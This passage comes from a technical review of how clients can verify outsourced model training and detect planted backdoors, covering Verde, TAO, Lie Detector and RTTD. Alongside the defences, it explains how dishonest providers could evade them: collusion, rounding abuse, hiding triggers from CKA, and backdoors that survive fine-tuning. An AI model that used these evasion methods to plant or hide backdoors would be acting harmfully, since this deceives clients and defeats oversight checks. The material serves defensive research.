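Srivastava and colleagues instead let the trainer and the auditor who checks its work use different chips. Both compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the discrepancies. This rounding fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in borderline cases.

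With these records, the two parties got identical weights on every pair of the three GPU types, both when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The records for the language model took up about 20 megabytes per step, or about 200 gigabytes over 10,000 steps, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices in each step.

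The trainer can abuse those 20 or so borderline cases by picking the rounding direction in each, which lets it choose among about a million slightly different results per step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, since every result still comes from the correct data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Verde comes with a library, RepOps, that avoids the need for the records by fixing the order of additions. When multiplying two matrices, the GPU may compute the entries of the result in any order and in parallel, but it must add the terms within each entry one after another. This wastes some of the hardware's capacity. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models take with RepOps than with Nvidia's own optimised routines.

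| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

The Llama models fare better on the larger chips, and Arun and colleagues did not optimise several operations that DistilBERT uses. They estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, so even the worst of these figures is small in comparison. But RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas developers commonly train in 16 bits and spread large models over many GPUs. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would extend to several GPUs but have not built this.

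### Allowing a tolerance

The alternative is to let results differ a little. In TAO, a provider publishes its result, and a challenger who gets a different one can start a search like Verde's. The two sides count as disagreeing only if the difference exceeds a tolerance set for each operation. For models of 1,000 to 5,000 operations, the search took 11 to 13 rounds, halving the list of operations each time. The challenger had to do between 0.4 and 1.2 times the computation of running the model once. The provider can use its normal software and loses only 0.3% in speed.

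A tolerance also lets a cheat make some changes to the results without being caught, and how large they can be depends on how the system designer sets it. Yao and colleagues tried two methods. One uses the rules of computer arithmetic to calculate the largest possible or plausible rounding error. The other measures how much results differ across four types of GPU and adds a safety margin. For language models, the measured tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

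To test the tolerances, Yao and colleagues played a dishonest provider that knows them. They altered the results of operations throughout the network, staying within the tolerances, to try to make the model give a different answer. Against the measured tolerances, no attack succeeded on any of three models, even when the researchers tripled the tolerances, and honest runs raised no false alarms. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, failed attacks covered only about 4% of the distance to the wrong answer. Against the worst-case tolerances, up to 12.6% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older and smaller model. A calculated tolerance that allows for errors partly cancelling out reduced these rates to at most 2.4% on Qwen3-8B and zero on BERT-large.

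The referee can check a calculated tolerance with a single proof. A measured tolerance is safer, but to apply it, TAO relies on a committee that repeats the disputed operation and votes, and most of the committee's members must be honest. A client who chose refereed delegation because it needs only one honest party then has to rely on an honest majority.

These experiments also tested only running a finished model. Yao and colleagues say that the method extends to training if the parties first search for the disputed step, but they did not test this, and training gives a cheat far more opportunities. If a cheat can shift a weight by up to τ in each step without detection, shifts in the same direction over 10,000 steps could add up to 10,000τ. Honest rounding errors of the same size fall in both directions and would typically add up to about 100τ. Later training might undo the shifts or amplify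 them, so we cannot tell from this sum whether a cheat could insert a backdoor. But a tolerance that is safe for one run of a model may not be safe for training.

### When both providers return the same wrong result

In Verde's protocol, the referee first compares the hashes of the two final states. If they match, the protocol ends with no dispute, so two colluding providers only have to return the same file. One can train the backdoored model and send a copy to the other, which doesn't need to train anything. Exact reproducibility makes this safer for them, because the client expects identical results and has no reason to find a perfect match suspicious.

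The client can also end up with a bad model when two providers cheat separately. Suppose B departs from its instructions at step 2,000 and C at step 6,000. The first difference appears at step 2,000, where C was still following its instructions, so C wins the dispute and the client accepts C's backdoored model. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if all k providers are dishonest, the referee exposes k − 1 of them and accepts the last one's wrong result. Under the distinct-attack assumption, the client is therefore sure to catch a cheating provider, but it may still end up with a backdoored model.

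### Random audits

The referee could check some of the work even when the providers agree. Suppose both have committed to their state after each of 10,000 steps, and the referee then picks 60 steps at random and has them recomputed. If the providers falsified 500 steps, the audit has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. If they falsified a single step, the chance is 0.6%.

Colluding providers need to falsify only one training step. They can train a backdoored model separately, replace the correct weights with its weights late in the run, and claim that an ordinary step produced them. The referee could look for such a jump by auditing the steps that change the weights most. Proof-of-learning relies on a similar check, and researchers have found ways to fake it.

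Recomputing a full step also requires a machine that can hold the whole model, which Verde's referee does not need. A client that rents this machine has to assume that its owner is not part of the collusion. The providers must also commit to their states before they learn which steps the referee will pick.

TAO instead audits whole jobs. If the referee audits a share φ of them at random, third parties challenge a further share φ_ch, and the tolerance lets a share ε₁ of frauds through, the chance of catching a cheat is

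d = (φ + φ_ch)(1 − ε₁).

If 5% of jobs are audited and ε₁ = 0.001, d is 4.995%. This gives little protection to a client who buys one training run, since cheating goes unnoticed about 19 times out of 20. However, a provider that cheats on 20 jobs has about a 64% chance of being caught at least once, if the audits are independent. Low audit rates can therefore deter a provider that has many customers and a lot to lose, such as a large deposit, but they are much less likely to deter one that wants to plant a single backdoor in one client's model.

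### Open challenges

The other defense against collusion is to let anyone dispute a result. A provider posts a commitment to its result, which becomes final only if nobody disputes it within a set period. The referee can be a program on a blockchain, as in *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* and in the prototype of TAO. A single honest outsider who repeats the work is then enough to expose two colluding providers.

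This outsider needs the training data, the starting weights and the settings. TAO is designed mainly for models whose weights are public. A company that fine-tunes a model on private records cannot publish those records, so it would have to admit a few challengers under contract, and the protection would depend on those few being honest. Srivastava and colleagues point out a similar problem with proprietary models, where only auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights can check the work. A dishonest trainer could refuse every auditor except its friends.

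The outsider also needs about as much computing power as the provider. Checking one answer from a language model takes seconds, but a challenger would have to repeat a whole training run before the objection period ends, so a run of several weeks would need a period at least that long. Challengers in TAO also pay their own costs and earn a reward only if they find fraud, so few people have a reason to look when cheating is rare.

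*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that needs no second provider. Even if the trainer colludes with the program that certifies its work, the client only has to trust some hashing steps that take little compute. The software that protects these steps runs on the trainer's computer, in a form meant to be hard to read or alter. The attacker in the paper controls the training script, data, memory and storage, with an ordinary user's access to the machine. A cloud company that owns the machine has more control, so instead of trusting a second provider, the client has to trust that the first cannot tamper with the protected software.

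### Faults in the client's own order

Verde assumes that the starting weights, data and settings supplied by the client are correct. If any of them is poisoned, two honest providers will return matching hashes and no dispute will begin. The same happens if there is a fault in the client's training script or in a library that both providers have to use, such as RepOps.

A client that compares finished models could reduce this risk by giving the two providers different base models or data from different sources, so that one poisoned model or data source would affect only one provider. Refereed delegation does not allow this because both providers must start from the same state and take the same steps. Otherwise, every hash would differ and the referee would have nothing to search for.

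## Experiments that compare two finished models

If the two providers use different base models, data or architectures, the client has to tell a backdoor from the harmless differences these choices create. Wang and colleagues' method, Lie Detector, first searches for a trigger that the two models react to differently. It then briefly retrains each model to judge whether someone planted the trigger or it exploits an ordinary weakness.

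The client needs the weights of both models because the search uses their gradients and the activity of their inner layers. This rules out fine-tuning services that never release the weights.

### Centered kernel alignment

Two models trained separately have no matching neurons, so the client cannot compare them neuron by neuron. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which inputs have similar representations in each model.

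The client runs the same n inputs through both models and records the activations (the outputs of the neurons) in one layer of each. It subtracts each neuron's average over the n inputs. For each model, it then fills in an n × n table K, in which the entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their activations. This entry is large when the model represents the two inputs alike. Both tables have the same size however many neurons the layers have, so the client can compare models with different architectures:

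CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries. The denominator removes differences in scale (‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries). The score is 1 if the two tables are the same up to scale and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose each model represents a picture by a single number. Model 1 gives 1 to each of two cats and −1 to each of two dogs. Model 2 gives the cats 10 and the dogs 4. Both models separate cats from dogs, so CKA is 1. If someone then adds a trigger to one of the dog pictures, and model 2 gives it 10, as if it were a cat, while model 1 still gives it −1, CKA falls to 1/3.

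If every picture carries the trigger, a backdoored classifier puts them all in the target class and loses most of the distinctions between them. A clean model still distinguishes cats from dogs, so the CKA between the two models should be low. Wang and colleagues measured CKA at four depths in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

| Depth | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
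|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Layer 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| Layer 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| Layer 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

CKA compares two models, so "clean" presumably means a pair of clean models and "backdoored" means a pair with one clean model and one backdoored model. The gap between their scores is widest at layer 4, which is why Lie Detector uses that layer. The gap is large, but the table has only one number per cell and doesn't show the spread, so we can't tell how often a pair of clean models would score as low as a backdoored pair.

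Wang and colleagues also justify CKA with a claimed theorem that the CKA of two models is proportional to how well they agree on the task. This is not true in general. In many networks, you can multiply one neuron's output by 1,000 and divide the weights applied to it by 1,000 without changing the model's answers. That neuron then dominates the table K, and CKA can change a great deal. The measurements support the method better than the theorem does. In another test, CKA worked better than three other similarity scores, especially on LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images.

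### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, already searched for triggers by optimisation, but in one model at a time. In this kind of search, the client describes a possible trigger by a mask m, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern p, which sets what to cover it with. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

For the bright pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit reader, m is 1 at one corner pixel and 0 everywhere else, and p is white at that pixel.

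There are too many possible masks and patterns to try them all, so the client starts with an arbitrary pair, applies it to about 1,000 clean images, and calculates a loss that should be low for a real trigger. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each pixel of m and p to reduce the loss. The client makes a small change and repeats the process many times. This is ordinary training, except that the client updates the mask and pattern while keeping the weights of both models fixed.

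Lie Detector's loss is

L(m, p) = α · L_CKA + β · L_OD + λ · (‖m‖₁ + ‖p‖₁),

where α, β and λ set the importance of each part.

- The output loss L_OD measures how far the model's output on the triggered images is from a chosen target. For a classifier, the target is a class. For CLIP it is a representation, and for LLaVA it is a text, which the loss compares one token at a time.
- The CKA loss L_CKA is 1 − CKA, calculated on the triggered images at layer 4. This is the only part of the search that compares the two models' representations.
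- The size penalty adds up the values in the mask and the pattern. Without it, the search could return a useless answer, such as painting a 5 over every digit to make the model read a 5.

The formula and the text contradict each other about the CKA loss. According to the text, the search maximises L_CKA to find inputs on which the models differ. In the formula, however, the search minimises the whole loss, and with a positive α this pushes CKA towards 1, which favours triggers on which the models agree. The intention is clear enough, and a negative α would fix the problem, but implementing the formula as printed would steer the search away from the backdoors it is meant to find.

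The client also has to choose a target for the output loss. For a classifier, it can try each class in turn, which means 10 searches for CIFAR-10 and 200 for TinyImageNet, the two image collections in the ResNet-18 experiments. Berta and colleagues ran another trigger search, K-Arm, on every pair of classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes. A client can't try every text that a language model could output. For language models, Wang and colleagues define the target as the output that the attacker chose, which a real client would not know, so their results on LLaVA may be better than a client could achieve.

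In principle, a client who compares two models doesn't have to guess what the backdoor looks like. Lie Detector loses part of this advantage because it searches for one small pattern that works on all images. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has no such pattern, since each input needs its own signature. The search still worked against ISSBA, an attack that uses a different trigger for every image. However, a network that has learned to detect such triggers may also respond to a cruder pattern, while a signature check accepts only valid signatures.

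### Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness

A trigger search can also find weaknesses in clean models, because a small adversarial pattern can often fool an honestly trained classifier. Two clean models need not share the same weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues used the trigger search alone, it wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ResNet-18 models, 30% of the clean models based on MiniGPT-4 (another language model that handles images), and 20% of the clean models of four other types.

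The fine-tuning test is meant to remove these false alarms. The client trains each model a little further on a tenth of its clean data and measures the attack success rate (ASR) of the trigger before and after. If f is the original model and f′ the fine-tuned one, the client flags the model as backdoored when

ASR(f) − ASR(f′) > 0.2.

Fine-tuning on clean data should weaken a planted association between the trigger and the target. An ordinary weakness is more likely to survive because it comes from how the model does its real task. For example, the client flags a model if the trigger works on 95% of images before fine-tuning and 60% after, but not if the rate falls only from 70% to 60%. The client tests each model separately, so it also learns which provider to blame.

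In the experiment, the test removed every false alarm and still flagged every backdoored model that the search had found, so the detection rate stayed at 100% for the four types of image model and at 90% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

However, the 20-point rule cannot flag a backdoor that works on 20% or fewer of triggered inputs. Jia and colleagues aim to detect any backdoor that succeeds more than 10% of the time on a ten-class task. An attacker selling fraudulent loan approvals would want a higher success rate, but one who only needs a safety system to fail occasionally might not.

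The test also leaves the client less independent than it hoped, because the client must hold clean data and be able to fine-tune both models. Fine-tuning is easy for a small classifier, but LLaVA has billions of parameters, and a client without suitable hardware might have to hire another provider to do it.

### Results on classifiers, CLIP and LLaVA

For each attack on ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. For each attack on CLIP and LLaVA, they tested 10 clean and 10 backdoored models. Most attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. They attacked ResNet-18 with ISSBA, the fixed patch from BadNets, and a faint pattern blended into the image. For CLIP, they replaced ISSBA with BadCLIP, an attack designed for that model. They attacked LLaVA with TrojanVLM and Shadowcast.

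They compared Lie Detector with several detectors that examine a single model. DECREE searches for triggers in models that turn images into representations, SEER searches for an image trigger and its target text together, and TED follows how a model's representation of an input changes from layer to layer. Averaged over the attacks, the preprint's tables give these rates (detected / false positives, in per cent):

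| Model and data | Lie Detector | SEER | DECREE | TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 0 | not tested | 93.3 / 3.3 | 96.7 / 5.0 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 99.2 / 1.7 | not tested | 95.0 / 3.3 | 90.0 / 8.3 |
| CLIP, Caltech101 | 97.5 / 1.7 | 95.8 / 0 | 76.5 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 20.0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 92.5 / 1.7 | 90.8 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 15.0 | 51.7 / 21.7 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 93.8 / 2.5 | 82.5 / 12.5 | 60.0 / 42.5 | 10.0 / 50.0 |
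| LLaVA, Flickr-30K | 90.0 / 7.5 | 80.0 / 7.5 | 50.0 / 40.0 | 10.0 / 52.5 |

Older detectors did much worse on the subtler attacks. Neural Cleanse detected 87.5% of the BadNets models on CIFAR-10 but only 10% of the ISSBA models on TinyImageNet, where it also flagged 40% of the clean models.

In the final conference version, Wang and colleagues report average improvements over the best existing methods of 4.4 percentage points for supervised models such as ResNet-18, 1.7 for self-supervised models such as CLIP, and 10.6 for models that generate text. The tests used few models. The CLIP tests cover six combinations of attack and dataset with 10 backdoored models each, so 1.7 points is one extra model out of 60. The gain on LLaVA, a text-generating model, is about four models out of 40.

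Lie Detector stands out on LLaVA, but some of the methods it was compared with there were weak. TED flagged five times as many clean models as backdoored ones, so reversing its verdicts would have given a better detector. This suggests that TED, which Wang and colleagues adapted with "only modest modifications", does not suit multimodal large language models (language models that also take images). They also claim that Lie Detector is the first method to detect backdoors effectively in such models. That depends on what counts as effective, since SEER detected 80 to 85% of them in the same experiment.

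These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from having a second model, which a client will want to know before paying a second provider. That is because Lie Detector also has the fine-tuning test, which needs only one model and could be added to SEER or DECREE. The main ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute) removes this test but keeps the second model. The most useful missing experiment would set α to zero, so that the search no longer compares representations. Lie Detector gets better results with CKA than with other similarity scores, which is some evidence that the comparison matters but doesn't measure how much it adds.

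### How far to trust the percentages

If a test raises no false alarms among 20 clean models, we can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 14%. At a rate of 14%, 20 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. With 10 clean models, the limit is 26%. If the three attacks on CIFAR-10 used different clean models, there were 60 without a false alarm, and the limit falls to about 5%.

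A few percentage points in the false positive rate matter a lot because most providers are probably honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor and the detector finds them all. A false positive rate of 14% adds about 139 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 is real. At a rate of 1%, about half the alarms would be real. The rates in the tables are also for single models, while the client always tests two. If each clean model has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the two chances are independent, an honest pair has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

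Some of the reported percentages don't fit the stated numbers of models. With 20 backdoored models, each one is worth 5 points, so a detection rate of 97.5% is impossible. The figure could be the accuracy over all 40 models, clean and backdoored. This would fit Lie Detector's result for ISSBA on TinyImageNet, since one false alarm and no misses give 97.5% accuracy and a 5% false positive rate. But Neural Cleanse has a 30% false positive rate against the blended trigger on the same dataset, which means it classified 14 of the 20 clean models correctly. Its accuracy over all 40 would then be at least 35%, but the table gives 15%. For CLIP and LLaVA, several false positive rates are 5%, although one false alarm among 10 clean models is 10%. Averages over repeated runs could explain some of these discrepancies.

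In the ResNet-18 experiments, the false positive rates also varied oddly with the attack. Each of the six rival detectors had its highest rate, or tied for it, in the ISSBA tests on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the rate for ABS rose from 5% with BadNets to 40% with ISSBA. A clean model has no backdoor, so a detector that examines one model at a time should raise about as many false alarms whichever attack the researchers are studying. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Perhaps Wang and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold for each attack.

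The reported figures also have smaller inconsistencies. The preprint claims 100% detection with no false positives across six architectures, but the adjacent table gives 90% for LLaVA and 80% for MiniGPT-4. For BadCLIP attacks on CLIP with the Caltech101 images, one table gives 95% detection with 5% false positives and another gives 90% with none. The preprint's abstract gives average gains of 5.4, 1.6 and 11.9 points, but the averages in its tables are 5.4 over DECREE and 1.7 and 10.6 over SEER. The conference version's figures for CLIP and LLaVA therefore look like corrections, but its 4.4 for supervised models must come from different data or a different comparison.

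Lie Detector may still work, since the difference in CKA is large and so is the lead over SEER on LLaVA. But a client shouldn't rely on the exact rates, least of all the false positive rate of zero, until someone repeats the experiment on many more clean pairs.

### How much honest models differ

Lie Detector's clean models may also be more alike than the models a client would get from two real companies. Companies choose different settings if the client leaves them any choice, and if the client picks dissimilar providers to avoid a common cause of failure, their honestly trained models will differ more.

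*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged two clean models. The detector examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights and compares this with the changes in clean models. Its threshold is the highest score among a few clean models set aside for the purpose. The two flagged models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The lower learning rate made smaller changes to their weights, and the detector flagged the unusual size of those changes as a sign of tampering.

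When the researchers rescaled the changes to a typical size before the comparison, the detector flagged none of six clean models, down from two, and still caught every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. With so few clean models, that result is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 39%. The margin above the threshold was also smaller for models other than SmolLM2, on which the researchers developed the method. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2 scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold, while those of Qwen scored 1.34 to 4.52 times a threshold set from a single clean model.

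CKA ignores overall scale, so this mistake would not affect Lie Detector in the same way, but other differences in settings might. Researchers could check this by measuring the CKA between honest models that differ in learning rate, training length, architecture and base model. They could then set the threshold from the least similar pairs.

### Attackers who know the detector

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the detector, so they test Lie Detector only against older attacks, which were not designed to defeat it.

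A dishonest provider could start by changing how aggressively it trains the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested this on existing detectors, including ones that search for triggers. Backdoors were much harder to detect when the attacker trained on the poisoned data either more aggressively or more gently than in the standard benchmarks. That study didn't test Lie Detector, but Lie Detector's first stage is a trigger search, and Wang and colleagues mostly used a single poisoning rate.

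The provider could also attack the comparison of representations directly. *BARBIE* (2025), which proposes a detector for single models, warns that attackers who adapt can easily defeat methods based on distances between a model's internal representations. CKA also misses a trigger that shifts every image's layer-4 activations by the same amounts, even if the shift is large enough to change the model's decision to the target class. CKA first subtracts each neuron's average, which removes the shift, so the score on triggered images is exactly what it would be without the trigger.

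A real network would probably achieve this only approximately, but the provider could train for it. It has the client's data, so it can train its own clean model and penalise the backdoored model whenever CKA between the two falls on triggered images. The honest competitor's model should resemble that clean model fairly well. The CKA term would then no longer help to find the trigger, but the output loss might still lead the search to it, and the client could then see that the two models give different labels.

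The fine-tuning test is easier to defeat, because it flags a backdoor only if fine-tuning lowers the attack success rate. If the backdoor survives intact, the client mistakes it for an ordinary weakness. The rewrite by Goldwasser and colleagues that shields a network from gradient descent would let a backdoor survive this way. Simpler backdoors can survive too. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) cites earlier findings that backdoors in language models persist through safety training.

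*BackFlush* (2026) suggests a test that doesn't need the old backdoor to fade, based on the observation that a language model with a backdoor learns a new one faster than a clean model does. The client pairs an invented trigger with an unwanted output, then measures the loss of the suspect model and a clean model on these examples at the start of training. If the suspect's loss is lower by more than a set threshold, the suspect probably already has a backdoor. A client with two providers could instead compare the two purchased models and suspect the one with the lower loss. However, differences unrelated to backdoors could also affect the loss, and if both models have backdoors, the gap could disappear.

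## Experiments that repeat parts of the training at several providers

When a client compares two finished models, the difference between them has built up over the whole training, and the client doesn't know how far apart two honestly trained models would have drifted. Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), from Jia and colleagues, reduces both problems by having several providers repeat the same short stretch of training from the same starting weights. Honest copies have little time to drift apart, and the differences among them show the client how much drift is normal.

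Unlike refereed delegation, RTTD does not require identical results. The providers can use different random seeds, and the client looks for a provider whose result is unusually far from the others'.

### A repeated sub-run, step by step

The client picks one provider as the primary server, which carries out the whole training. The client splits the job into sub-runs of k steps and downloads the weights after each one. For m of these sub-runs, chosen at random, it also sends the starting weights, data and settings to the other n − 1 providers. The primary server can't know which sub-runs were chosen unless another provider tells it.

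Suppose there are 16 servers and the client assumes that at least half of them are honest (r = 0.5).

1. The client measures the distance between every two returned models, which gives 16 · 15 / 2 = 120 distances.
2. It sorts them by size. Eight honest models form 28 pairs, so the client looks at every stretch of 28 consecutive distances and picks the one with the smallest variance. It takes these to be the distances between honest models.
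3. To judge one server, the client takes that server's 15 distances to the others. An honest server should have seven honest partners, so the client looks for seven distances that resemble the 28.
4. It compares the seven with the 28 using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. The p-value is the probability of such a large gap if both sets had the same source. Below 0.01, the client treats the server as dishonest.

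Step 2 works only if the dishonest servers plant different backdoors, so that their models differ from each other as well as from the honest ones. The client also has to choose r, and a wrong guess can make the cluster unreliable. If only six of the 16 servers are honest, they form only 15 pairs, so a stretch of 28 distances must include at least 13 that involve a backdoored model.

Passing the check shows only that a server behaved correctly during that sub-run. If the primary server can plant its backdoor in a single step, the chance that the client repeats that step is m · k / T, where T is the total number of steps. A client that repeats four of 40 sub-runs has a 10% chance. Jia and colleagues think the client's real odds are better, because later training tends to erase a backdoor unless it is reinforced, and because the primary server doesn't know when training will end. The second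 reason is weak if the learning rate falls on a familiar schedule, since the server can then guess when training will end. Later training also would not erase a backdoor in a network protected by Goldwasser and colleagues' rewrite.

### The Zest distance

The client needs a single number for how much two models differ. Comparing the weights directly can mislead, because swapping two neurons in a layer together with their connections changes the network's list of weights but not its answers. Comparing predictions avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

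RTTD mostly uses a compromise called Zest. Jia, Chen and colleagues developed it in *A Zest of LIME* (2022) for two other purposes, detecting stolen models and checking machine unlearning (removing the influence of some training examples from a model). Zest compares how the two models produce their answers on a set of reference images.

The client cuts each image into segments, hides some of them at random, and asks the model to classify what is left. After many such queries, it fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's answer from which segments were visible. The weights in this formula show how much each segment counts towards each class. The client joins the weights from all reference images into one long list s, the model's signature. The distance between two models is

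1 − ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ / (‖s₁‖ · ‖s₂‖),

which is 0 when the signatures point in the same direction.

For example, a photograph of a horse might be divided into three segments: the head, the body and a corner of sky. One honest model gives them weights of 4, 2 and 0 towards "horse", and another gives 4, 3 and 0, so the distance between the two models is about 0.02. A backdoored model that has learned to respond to a trigger in the corner might give weights of 2, 1 and 4. Its distance from either honest model is about 0.5.

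It isn't obvious that a real backdoor would show up like this, since the reference images contain no trigger. Jia and colleagues argue that learning a second task changes a model's behaviour in general. A finding by Berta and colleagues offers a more specific explanation. They planted backdoors by adding unrelated images to one class, such as pictures of fruit to the class "horse". In many cases, the model then also assigned other unfamiliar images, unrelated to the backdoor, to the poisoned class. Half-hidden pictures are unfamiliar too, so a backdoored model may treat them similarly.

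### Sixteen servers, eight of them dishonest

Jia and colleagues simulated the providers on their own machines. In the main experiments, eight servers trained honestly and each of the other eight planted its own backdoor. Three used visible patches of different sizes, as in BadNets. Of the other five, one warped the image slightly, one reduced its colour palette, one blended in a trigger so that it left few traces in the model's inner layers, and two used versions of an attack in which a separate network generates the trigger. The researchers set the attacks to keep accuracy on clean images close to normal, even if the backdoor then worked only slightly more often than chance.

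| Task | Model | Accuracy of honest training | Where the repeated sub-run falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-20 | 91.8% | 2,000 steps, after 100 of 200 epochs |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-11 | 92.5% | 1,500 steps, after 30 of 60 epochs |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | VGG-19, already trained | 72.4% | 5,000 further steps |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, all 28 distances between honest models fell into a single bar of the histogram, while the distances involving a backdoored model spread over a wide range.

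Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious servers, and its one error was to flag an honest server, with a p-value of 0.002, in a run that checked an early stage of training. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified. Neural Cleanse, the older trigger search, missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the poisoned data at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

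One false alarm among 120 honest servers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and the chance of a false accusation grows when the client repeats several sub-runs. At a rate of 1 in 120, an honest primary server has an 8% chance of at least one false accusation over ten independent checks. Jia and colleagues point out that a p-value threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the error, but they could see this only after the experiment. The threshold of 0.01 also does not mean that 1% of honest servers will fail, because the test assumes two independent samples, whereas an honest server's seven distances are usually among the 28 that the client compares them with.

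The perfect detection rate also covers fewer than 120 distinct attacks, because the same eight recur from run to run. The paper lists only one hardware configuration, so the experiments may have included little of the variation between real companies' chips and software. No other research group appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

RTTD can find backdoors that barely work because it looks for any departure from the instructions. With the attack that generates its own triggers, the backdoored models stayed far from the clean ones even when the attack success rate was no better than guessing. However, a failed test doesn't prove sabotage. Berta and colleagues, whose method also measures distances between models, warn that a provider could also fail because it trained for fewer epochs to save money or followed the instructions carelessly. The client may want to know about those departures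 too.

Some runs started from weights that already contained a backdoor. RTTD rightly did not flag the honest servers that continued training from those weights, but this means that a poisoned base model passes the check, as it does in refereed delegation.

### Language models

In a small test, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic. Three of the five servers were honest, one planted a backdoor triggered by special words, and one planted a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. RTTD classified all five servers correctly.

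BERT was used as a classifier here, and Zest works only for classifiers. Jia and colleagues write that they know of no distance that captures the behaviour of a text-generating model. Centered kernel alignment might work, since Wang and colleagues used it on LLaVA in Lie Detector, but that would need testing. The client also has to pass the weights from one provider to another, so RTTD can't check a fine-tuning service that doesn't release its weights.

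### Learning rate, sub-run length and timing

RTTD depends on honest models staying close together, and the learning rate has the largest effect on that. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a rate of 0.01. When Jia and colleagues raised it to 0.1, the distances between honest models varied so much that the method could no longer find their cluster reliably.

They consider this a minor limitation because the client sets the learning rate, and large rates are usual only early in training. But a rate of 0.1 is not unusual. Berta and colleagues started with it when they trained a similar network on the same images, then lowered it gradually. A client with such a schedule would have to leave early training unchecked or accept more errors there. RTTD is better suited to fine-tuning, which usually starts from a trained model and takes small steps.

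The beginning of training is difficult for a similar reason. From random starting weights, the first few batches can push honest models in different directions. The paper's appendix reports 74.0% accuracy for sub-runs that begin at step 0, while its main text mentions one error among 32 models in the early stages, or about 97% accuracy. Until somebody explains the difference, planning with the lower figure is safer. Jia and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, later honest training removed backdoors planted only at the start.

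The honest models stayed close together at every sub-run length from 400 to 4,000 steps, or about one to ten epochs. In theory, a single step would be best, since only hardware and software could then make honest providers' results differ. But the client would have to move the weights back and forth after every step, and some providers might refuse such short jobs.

### Attackers who know the method

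Jia and colleagues tested attackers who knew which distance the client used, and others who also knew the exact reference images. Both groups tried to make a backdoored model look close to a clean one.

Backdoor attacks could succeed when the client compared weights directly. Networks with similar weights can still behave differently, so some backdoored models ended up as close to the honest models as the honest models were to each other. No attack succeeded against Zest. The researchers tried a simple and a sophisticated backdoor on traffic signs, with five attempts for each backdoor and level of knowledge, and even the best attempts stayed outside the honest range. Knowing the reference images hardly helped the attacker. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because images in a tidy academic dataset are so alike that an attacker can guess suitable ones. Attempts on CIFAR-10 also failed. Centered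 kernel alignment resisted the attack on weights, but nobody designed an attack against it specifically, so its resistance is less certain.

These results cover only the attacks that one team thought of, and theory limits what they can show. Querying a model does not reveal the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. Zest only queries models, so the Zest distance between a model with this backdoor and an honest copy would look normal, even though Jia and colleagues write that every backdoor, by definition, alters the model's global behaviour. The weights would probably look odd, which is a reason to measure both distances, although an attacker can defeat the weight comparison when it is used alone.

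### How many honest servers the test needs

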